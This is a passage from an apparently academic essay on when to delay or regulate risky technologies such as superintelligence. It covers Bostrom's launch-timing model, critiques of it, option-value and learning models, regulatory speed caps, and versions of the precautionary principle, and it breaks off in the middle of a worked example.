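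He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about another 1,400. Launching it with a chance x of immediate universal death therefore gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching it gives 40. The launch increases life expectancy if

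x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If success would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Most of the difference between these figures comes from years that people would live in later centuries. Bostrom's first calculation counts those years fully, but in later ones he discounts the future, often by 3% a year. At that rate, the long life is worth about 33 present years and the ordinary one about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. Even 44% is far higher than the risks that Jones's planner would accept for wealth alone.

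Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. To model this diminishing value, he uses a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics research. This coefficient is low enough that, if everyone had exactly 40 or exactly 1,400 years left, it would lower the undiscounted threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

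A stricter version of the same idea holds that a life is more or less complete at about 70, so later years add little. This "full cup" view would limit the value of long life much as Jones's utility function limits the value of wealth. Bostrom agrees that it would justify much longer delays, but he rejects it. He suspects that extra years at 80 seem less valuable because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would remove. That is a reasonable reply about the years just after 70, but it is much less clear how valuable life would be after 700 years, and the 97% figure depends on that value.

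### How long to wait

Few people would choose between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, his formula tells them to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate of safety progress. The table gives the formula's delays in years, without discounting.

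| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Risk at which waiting should end | 69% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

The longest delays tend to occur when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless. If safety work achieves nothing and the risk is extremely high, then in the model it is best never to launch. A 3% discount rate lengthens the delay for a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because it reduces the value of the distant benefit but barely reduces the loss from an early death.

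The table assumes that people could launch superintelligence today, that they know the risk, and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom relaxes each of these assumptions. In a later model, he assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can test the system and use it to help them. Progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slow for a long time. In this model, the best policy is often to pause for some months or a few years once such a system exists, and in many cases to reach that stage sooner than people otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry beforehand depends on the assumed pattern of safety progress.

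In another version, safety tests give some information about how dangerous the system is. People then do better with a policy that responds to the results than with a fixed launch date, which is an example of option value. Existing people could also reasonably wait much longer for a safe launch if new medicines greatly reduced deaths from ageing without superintelligence.

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move AI development into military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance much more abruptly afterwards. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. He is less worried about a pause in which the leading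 developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. They count against certain kinds of pauses at certain times, and a reader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high could agree that all of them are real and still want a pause.

### Whose lives count?

The biggest disagreement is about who the calculation leaves out. If safety progress is 10% a year, the wait ends when the risk falls to 19% under Bostrom's formula, but about 1% under the rule for humanity's survival. The mathematics is almost the same, but the background danger is 25 times larger in his version because 2.5% of existing people die each year, while humanity as a whole very probably continues.

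An individual death and an extinction are equivalent only if the only people who matter are those alive now. Bostrom argued for the opposite emphasis in a 2003 paper, which he recalls as showing that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk and future generations counted. The surgery analogy also leaves out future generations, because a failed heart operation does not kill the patient's grandchildren or prevent anyone from being born.

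The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he attacks Bostrom's paper for its single-minded focus on people alive today. He argues that it misrepresents even those people, because it measures their welfare and mostly ignores what they want, and many of them care about future generations. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%.

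He offers no survey to support this, and people's answers to such an unfamiliar question might not be stable. But the burden of proof falls at least partly on Bostrom, because his thresholds are supposed to describe what is good for these same people. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out because the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live. That reasoning doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue.

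Existing people also have conflicting interests. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill may die before a safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for decades. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. Jones finds a similar split by income, because poorer people gain more from each rise in consumption and so have more reason to gamble than the rich do. But there can be only one first launch, so any date imposes the level of risk that some people prefer on everyone else.

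An average also doesn't show who receives the benefit. Bostrom explains in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe could stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies. Under that reading of the simple model, it would be worth adopting a technology that was certain to kill 96% of people and give 1,400 more years of life to each of the rest, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would call this an improvement. Jones acknowledges a related weakness in his own model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he says this could justify more conservative limits.

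Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Majority support would not make the risk fair to the minority, but it is a much stronger requirement than an analyst's finding that the gamble would benefit people on average.

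Bostrom anticipates part of this criticism. He writes that the person-affecting view is only one perspective, leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97% is thus a result about life expectancy under stated assumptions, and he does not recommend launching at that risk. Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then retreat from it when challenged. Häggström has a point about presentation, since the paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without restricting this to existing people, and it ends with practical advice to move quickly. The arithmetic is still useful to anyone who gives existing people's lifespans some weight, but a government would have to decide how much weight to give them before it could use the arithmetic to set a launch date.

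### Growing out of danger

Even someone who cares mainly about future generations might have a reason to want faster technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the possibility that civilisation is passing through a dangerous period and would be safer after it. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk from each level of technology is its yearly risk multiplied by the years civilisation spends there. Advancing twice as fast halves the time spent at every level, and therefore the total risk.

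Stopping technological progress would eventually be fatal in this model, because the yearly risk would never fall. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. But faster progress helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and the simple model gives no reason to expect that.

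In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same concave utility that makes Jones's planner cautious makes people willing to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The yearly risk first rises with new technology, then falls as spending on safety overtakes it. If the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run, even under the planner's best policy.

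An illustrative simulation starts with a present risk of 0.1% a year and sets the coefficient at 1.5. In this simulation, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points, so the leap would do more harm than good if it carried a one-off 2% chance of catastrophe.

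The argument is therefore much weaker for transition risk. If each new technology is a separate dangerous experiment, running all of them sooner leaves the total danger unchanged, while stopping would avoid the remaining ones. A reader of an early draft raised this objection in a forum thread, *existential risk and economic growth 1*, suggesting that if growth halted for a thousand years, the yearly risk might drop nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, but they find that good safety policy makes speed helpful in more cases.

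Their result also applies only when every relevant technology speeds up together. If dangerous inventions arrive faster but protective ones do not, acceleration can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe, and they give a mathematical example of this. Speeding up AI alone might lower or raise the risk, depending on whether it helps more with defences or with weapons.

The model also assumes that somebody notices the danger and can act on it. In another discussion of the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter replied that countries, however rich, build dangerous technologies because they fear falling behind rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI's goals become fixed before people realise that growth is increasing the risk, the extra spending on safety may never happen.

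A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is a good objection to the assumption that zero growth is safe, but it does not show that AI development in particular is now too slow.

### Paying for safety

In both Jones's first model and Bostrom's simplest one, the choice is whether to accept a given risk, but people can also pay to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when by his estimate the United States gave up about 4% of its national income, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

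If American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum is about 5% of national income annually. This assumes the spending removes the whole risk, and if it removed only half, the same argument would justify half as much. In the fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

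That last result does not depend on settling the dispute over whose lives count. Shulman and Thornley make the same argument about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation's interests, already justifies spending far more than governments now do on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They also observe that if the far future counts for enough, governments should reduce existential risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this.

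The amount of safety gained from the money and time is far less certain. Gan models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its systems more capable, and researching safety. In the model, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month and to finish no more than a year late.

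Safety research would then have to reduce the final system's risk by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Nobody has yet measured how productive safety research is, but at the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes about three months with all the computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, so it cannot meet the target if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. If the research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, one feasible schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and reduces the value of the laboratory's services to customers over five years by 13%.

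## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

In Bostrom's model, delay is worthwhile because safety research makes the technology less dangerous. Delay can also be worthwhile if the technology doesn't change, because people may learn whether it is dangerous while they wait.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. A developer who waits can still build if the land turns out to matter little, but nobody can restore the land if it is built on and turns out to be precious. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, called this asymmetry the irreversibility effect. It gives waiting an extra benefit, a form of option value, that a comparison of today's expected values does not include.

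### Adopt now or wait?

Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Waiting reduces the benefit or harm by a fifth, because people then have the technology for a shorter time.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Wait until the truth is known, then adopt only if it is good | 0.7 × 8 | 5.6 |
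| Adopt now, and undo it at a total loss of 2 if it is bad | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 | 6.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and adopt anyway | 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 16 | 0.8 |

Irreversible adoption has a positive expected value, but the expected value of waiting is more than five times as high. The entire advantage comes from the option to refuse the technology in the 30% of cases where it is harmful. Arrow and Fisher's extra benefit is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it, which here is 5.6 − 0.8 = 4.8.

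These figures are plain averages, so the argument doesn't assume risk aversion, but it still gives a reason to consider outcome variance. A technology worth +16 with a probability of 70% and −34 with a probability of 30% has the same expected value of 1, but waiting to find out which is true is worth about 9 instead of 5.6. When people can learn the result before committing themselves, a wider spread makes waiting more valuable because the good results are better and people can still refuse the technology if the result is bad.

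With the same numbers, if adoption is irreversible, waiting for the truth is better unless the loss from delay exceeds about 86% of the benefit. If people can undo adoption for a loss of 2, waiting is better only if the loss from delay is below about 9% of the benefit. A shopper who can return an oven, for example, should just try it. Waiting is worthwhile when adoption is hard to undo and time brings information, and usually isn't otherwise.

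### When future knowledge argues for less caution

The choice in the example is all or nothing. Many real choices are about quantity, such as how much fossil fuel to burn this decade. In those cases, the prospect of learning more can have the opposite effect.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a good whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage is. Once people know more, they can use the good freely if it is fairly harmless and cut back if it isn't. This flexibility makes them better off on average, so they have less reason to sacrifice now for the future. But it also makes their future welfare more variable, because it will depend on what the scientists find, and prudent people set more aside for a more variable future.

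Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning justifies more prevention today only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. They measure prudence as −u‴/u″ and risk aversion as −u″/u′, where u is the utility function and each prime marks a derivative. For the family of utility functions in Jones's table, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. With the higher coefficients common in economics, expecting to learn more later is a reason to prevent less and use more of the good today.

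Irreversibility is a separate effect and still favours holding back. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept this but conclude that the general advice to take precautions early has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh irreversibility. "We will know more in ten years" is therefore an incomplete argument for caution. It is strong if an early mistake would be permanent and waiting would sacrifice little, but much weaker if people can adjust their use every year.

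### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting was worthwhile in the example because people learned the truth without using the technology, which often isn't possible. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its worst effects. By the time those effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early British inquiry into the motor car that identified dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem.

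Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and are cheap to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. In the worked example, that means lowering the cost of undoing adoption so that people can learn from using a technology.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked what he called trial without error, a rule that nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm. People discover many dangers, and many ways to prevent them, only by trying things, so a society that forbids risky trials also gives up the safety it would have gained from them. Wildavsky thought that when dangers are hard to predict, it is usually better to build the ability to cope with surprises than to try to prevent each one in advance.

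This is a good description of how ovens and cars became safer, because their failures were mostly small and visible, and manufacturers could correct the next model. It helps little with a technology whose first clear failure might be ruinous. Between these extremes, the best policy depends on whether we learn more by waiting or by using the technology, and economists have recently built models of both.

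### If time alone teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a new technology simply as time passes. Each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the technology does more damage the more capable it has become.

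In their illustration, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety, and by Bayes' rule the chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60. After a disaster, half of the sectors that had switched to the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output.

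The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow as confidence grows. The table shows the timing the formula gives if the old technology improves by 2% a year.

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | after about 18 years | after about 9 years |
| Half have switched | after about 35 years | after about 48 years |
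| All have switched | after a little over 40 years | after almost 60 years |

The more promising technology starts sooner but takes longer to spread everywhere. It spreads more slowly because future harm grows with the technology's capabilities, while the model discounts that harm by only 4% a year. At 2.6% growth, permanent damage is as bad as about 71 years of damage at its present level, and at 3.8% growth, as bad as 500 years. A few years' delay loses only a small part of the very large future benefits.

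This result suggests that a larger potential benefit doesn't always justify faster adoption. But the 500 comes from a growth rate almost equal to the discount rate, and from permanent harm that grows as fast as the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption when the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse.

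Private firms would adopt too quickly in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each sector. A cruder policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology and bans it in the others until a set date.

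### If use teaches

The long delays depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's simplifying assumption that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real use.

His model has two periods. The more widely people use the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to detect any harm before the second. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even if they could learn nothing, and a pessimist is someone who would refuse it in that case. The table shows how the chance to learn changes what each should do in the first period.

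| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using it | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, and some pessimists adopt more |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists do not change |

For example, a technology might bring +1 in each of two periods if it is safe and −2 if it is harmful, with both periods counting equally. Someone who could learn nothing would use it everywhere at a 30% chance of harm but nowhere at 35%. If use reveals harm but adoption is permanent, the best starting points are much closer together, at about 58% of possible uses for a 30% chance of harm and 46% for a 35% chance. If adoption can be undone, it is best to start everywhere immediately in both cases, because the knowledge is then worth more than the loss from a bad first period.

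The kind of harm therefore matters a lot. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the process behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with many drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans's column in Project Syndicate, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them.

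Small experiments, like the partial bets that Alexander's readers proposed, help only if any failure stays small and somebody notices it early. Even when adoption is permanent in Gans's model, the harm from a first trial is limited to the share of uses involved. The model has no outcome in which a single trial ruins everyone, so it cannot justify trials of a technology that might do that.

### A limit on speed

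People learn about most new technologies both by expanding them and by waiting. Engineers learn from building a larger system, and some side effects appear only after years, whatever the system's size. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. Expanding a technology provides information but risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while keeping it at its present scale also provides information but delays the benefits.

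In the model, a firm decides how far to expand the technology in each period, and a regulator sets the rules. The regulator doesn't know what the firm may have learned or exactly what it wants. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it would keep much of the gain or suffer only part of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adjustable cap on how much the technology can expand in each period. The regulator works out how far she would expand it herself, given what she knows, and sets the cap there. Below the cap, the firm decides freely and pays no tax. The regulator sets the next cap based on what people have learned from using the technology and from the passage of time. She can raise the cap if the evidence is encouraging, or stop the expansion if it is bad.

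The cap guarantees that the expected result for society is at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly with her own information, whatever the firm has learned and however keen it is on risk. If the firm expands as far as the cap allows, it does what she would have done. If it stops short, it must have learned something discouraging or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Society benefits from that restraint too, because it has more to lose and less to gain from expansion than the firm does. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

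A regulator may later want to abandon a rule that looks good today, and a firm that expects this might expand faster or slower than it otherwise would to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adjustable cap is time-consistent, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot switch to a rule that is sometimes better for society and never worse. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adjustable cap is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Time consistency is useful in practice because governments find it hard to bind their successors.

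The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Expanding the technology must increase the damage if it is harmful and the benefit if it is beneficial. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out rival developers. The guarantee covers the average result given the regulator's beliefs, so if she wrongly thinks a dangerous technology is almost certainly safe, she will set the cap too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

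Koh and Sanguanmoo had reached a different recommendation in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which modeled firms that learned only by developing the technology further. They proposed a fixed fee for taking part in risky research and a hard limit on how far it could go. Because further research would not raise the fee, a firm that received bad news would have no tax reason to continue or to stop, and would decide based on the news.

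The hard limit protects against "weak optimism", in which a firm that has seen no disaster may become just confident enough to keep going, while a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Under a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research, this can continue until the harm to society is arbitrarily large. If the regulator is also learning, she can move the limit as her beliefs change. The 2024 limit controls how far development goes, whereas the 2026 cap also controls when each step happens, because the passage of time now provides information.

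### Preparing to act without slowing down

If a technology turns out to be safe, a cap on it will have held back its benefits. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can gain much of the value of waiting without this loss. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate it well later.

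One argument against waiting has four premises. AI may bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what form these changes will take. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight. It takes years to build institutions that can provide this oversight, so a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably act too late.

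Most of their proposals concern information and staff. They want AI companies to report on their most advanced systems, governments to test those systems, and the law to protect employees who report serious dangers. They also want agencies to hire more experts than they currently need, and companies to guard their systems better against theft. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

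They also want rules that officials can update easily. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new law. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

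Winter and Bullock acknowledge that agencies with more power might use it too early or for bad purposes, and they rely on elected officials to supervise them. They say less about the opposite danger, that the moment to act may pass before anyone recognises it. An option has value only if somebody uses it in time. Their own examples make this a serious worry. Experts underestimated Covid-19 in early 2020, and the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, though both had plenty of data. Weak optimism makes the problem worse, because every month without a disaster looks like another reason to continue.

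The worked example shows roughly how reliable the warning must be. Suppose that people adopt the technology now and can undo it for a loss of 2, but only if they recognise the harm in time. Otherwise they lose the full 20. If q is the probability that they recognise it in time, adopting now is worth 1 + 5.4q. Waiting is worth 5.6, so adopting now is better only if q is above about 85%. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 20, q would have to be almost 99%.

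Better information and more experts would raise that probability. The objection is only to treating them as a full substitute for slowing down when the possible loss is very large. Winter and Bullock themselves suggest a partial remedy, which is to write rules in advance that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a system passing a test for a dangerous ability. Officials would then not have to recognise the decisive moment under pressure, but they would still have to choose the right test beforehand and run it early enough.

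## What do precautionary principles require?

The triggers that Winter and Bullock suggest would each cover one specific danger. Governments have adopted a far more general advance rule, the precautionary principle, for serious threats that scientists cannot yet confirm. It has more than 20 versions, ranging from one that only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing to one that would stop almost any new activity.

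### The main texts

The precautionary principle developed in West Germany in the 1970s, in response to problems such as acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, states should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. They need to apply this only according to their capabilities.

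Principle 15 demands less than it seems to. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies with it, provided they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. For example, a government could say that it would rather spend the money on schools.

The *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998) presents a nonbinding statement by a conference of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement doesn't mention cost. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and asks for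 an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action.

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has legal force and bases the Union's environmental policy on the precautionary principle, but the treaty never defines the term. *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out guidelines for applying it. Under these guidelines, officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If they identify a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty, whether to act becomes a political decision.

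The Commission allows officials to do nothing, fund research, warn the public or, if nothing else would work, impose a total ban. Any measure must be proportionate to the level of protection society has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, though they give health more weight than economic considerations. They must also review the measure as the science develops.

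The European Commission decides case by case whether producers must prove a product safe or consumers must prove it dangerous. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers must show the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Precaution has since become a general principle of EU law, although Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, thinks parts of its structure are still unclear.

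### Three adjustable parts

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must connect the activity to that harm, and a remedy specifies what to do. Per Sandin's similar analysis from 1999 includes a fourth part, which specifies whether the remedy is compulsory or merely allowed.

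| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| Commission, 2000 | Effects inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern, but no full assessment | A proportionate response, from research to a ban | Case by case |
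| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not established | Take precautionary measures | On the proponent |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | Significant harm to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prevent the activity until science shows that no damage will occur | On the proponent |

The last row comes from testimony to a US Senate committee by Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) calls the Rio version weak, Wingspread strong and Blackwelder's super-strong. Read literally, Blackwelder's standard of proof is 100%, which is higher than a criminal court requires.

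Some scientists study or create unfamiliar viruses to learn which ones might cause a pandemic, and this research illustrates the effect of each part. If the damage condition is "a pandemic", a rule covers only the most dangerous of these experiments, but if it is "any illness", the rule also covers experiments that could at worst give a technician a cold. A knowledge condition of "this virus has escaped from laboratories before" applies to a few viruses, while "an escape is conceivable" applies to nearly all of them. The remedy could be anything from better air filters to a ban. Depending on whether all three parts are lenient or strict, the rule could change little or end most of microbiology.

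The parts also interact. Turner and Hartzell observe that the less evidence a rule requires before people act, the less they will know about which remedy would work. If people must act on a danger as soon as they can imagine it, they will often have to act before they understand what causes it.

### Does a strong principle forbid everything?

Critics argue that the principle is either trivial or irrational. They say the weak version is true but useless, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking any precaution. That is a little too dismissive, because Rio's drafters were probably thinking of people who wanted to postpone limits on greenhouse gases until the evidence was complete.

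The objection to strong versions is more serious. Virus research could start a pandemic, so a strong principle forbids it. But the research might also provide the means to stop the next natural pandemic, so a ban could lead to millions of deaths. The ban therefore also threatens human health, and the principle forbids it too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that a strong principle is paralysing because every option carries risks. He thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

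Manson made a similar objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. The usual reply is that God might instead punish people who believe in order to avoid punishment. Similarly, one can always imagine a precaution leading to catastrophe in the long run.

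The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule even when only one side carries a danger. He proved that always preferring the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome conflicts with other plausible requirements of rational choice, including that a large enough benefit can make up for a slightly higher chance of death. People accept that trade-off whenever they drive across town to see a friend. A defender could reject this requirement when humanity's survival is at stake, but the rule would then be as absolute as the Kelly criterion.

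### Attempts to repair it

Turner and Hartzell accept Manson's criticism and extend it. They try to make the Wingspread wording, which seems to escape his objection, more precise by naming who must act, separating harm to health from harm to the environment, and limiting the remedy to cost-effective measures. Each change creates a new difficulty. For instance, without the limit on cost there is always one more precaution to take, but applying the limit requires the economic estimates that many of the principle's supporters wanted to avoid. They suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They allow that vagueness may be useful in a political movement's slogan, but not in a rule for making decisions.

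Lauren Hartzell (later Hartzell-Nichols) proposed replacing the single precautionary principle with many, each designed for particular circumstances. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that this position is stable. If the many principles have something substantial in common, there is a unified principle after all. If they don't, a treaty that calls for "the precautionary principle" calls for nothing definite. This is a problem for treaties, but it doesn't show that a specific rule for, say, virus laboratories would be bad.

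Steel also rejects several other replies to the charge of paralysis:

- Sandin suggests that a precaution makes sense only in relation to one danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection, so the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring resistance when doctors decide what their general practice should be.
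- Some philosophers hold that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it, so harm from a technology counts for more than harm from its absence. But a regulation is also something that a government does, so the stronger duty applies to the harm it causes too.
- Others would ignore any danger supported by too little evidence. This doesn't help when the evidence for both dangers is above the threshold.

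His own solution makes proportionality precise through two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. He adds a general constraint that the chosen version must not let scientific uncertainty prevent all action.

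A rule banning anything that might contribute to a pandemic fails the consistency test for virus research, because the ban itself might contribute to one. A rule requiring safer methods for the same activities could pass. If scientists can learn nearly as much from weakened strains in a more secure laboratory, there is little reason to fear that the requirement will leave the world unprepared. This version answers Sunstein well because it permits some action while still requiring some caution. It works best when engineers can remove a technology's harm while keeping most of its benefit.

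The harder case is one in which weakened strains teach nothing and the only choices are to allow the research or ban it. Suppose that the research has a 3% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. A ban has a 1% chance of leaving the world defenceless against a natural pandemic that kills 100 million. Consider two versions of the principle:

- Reject any option with at least a 2% chance of causing 10 million deaths or more.
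- Reject any option with at least a 0.5% chance of causing 50 million deaths or more.

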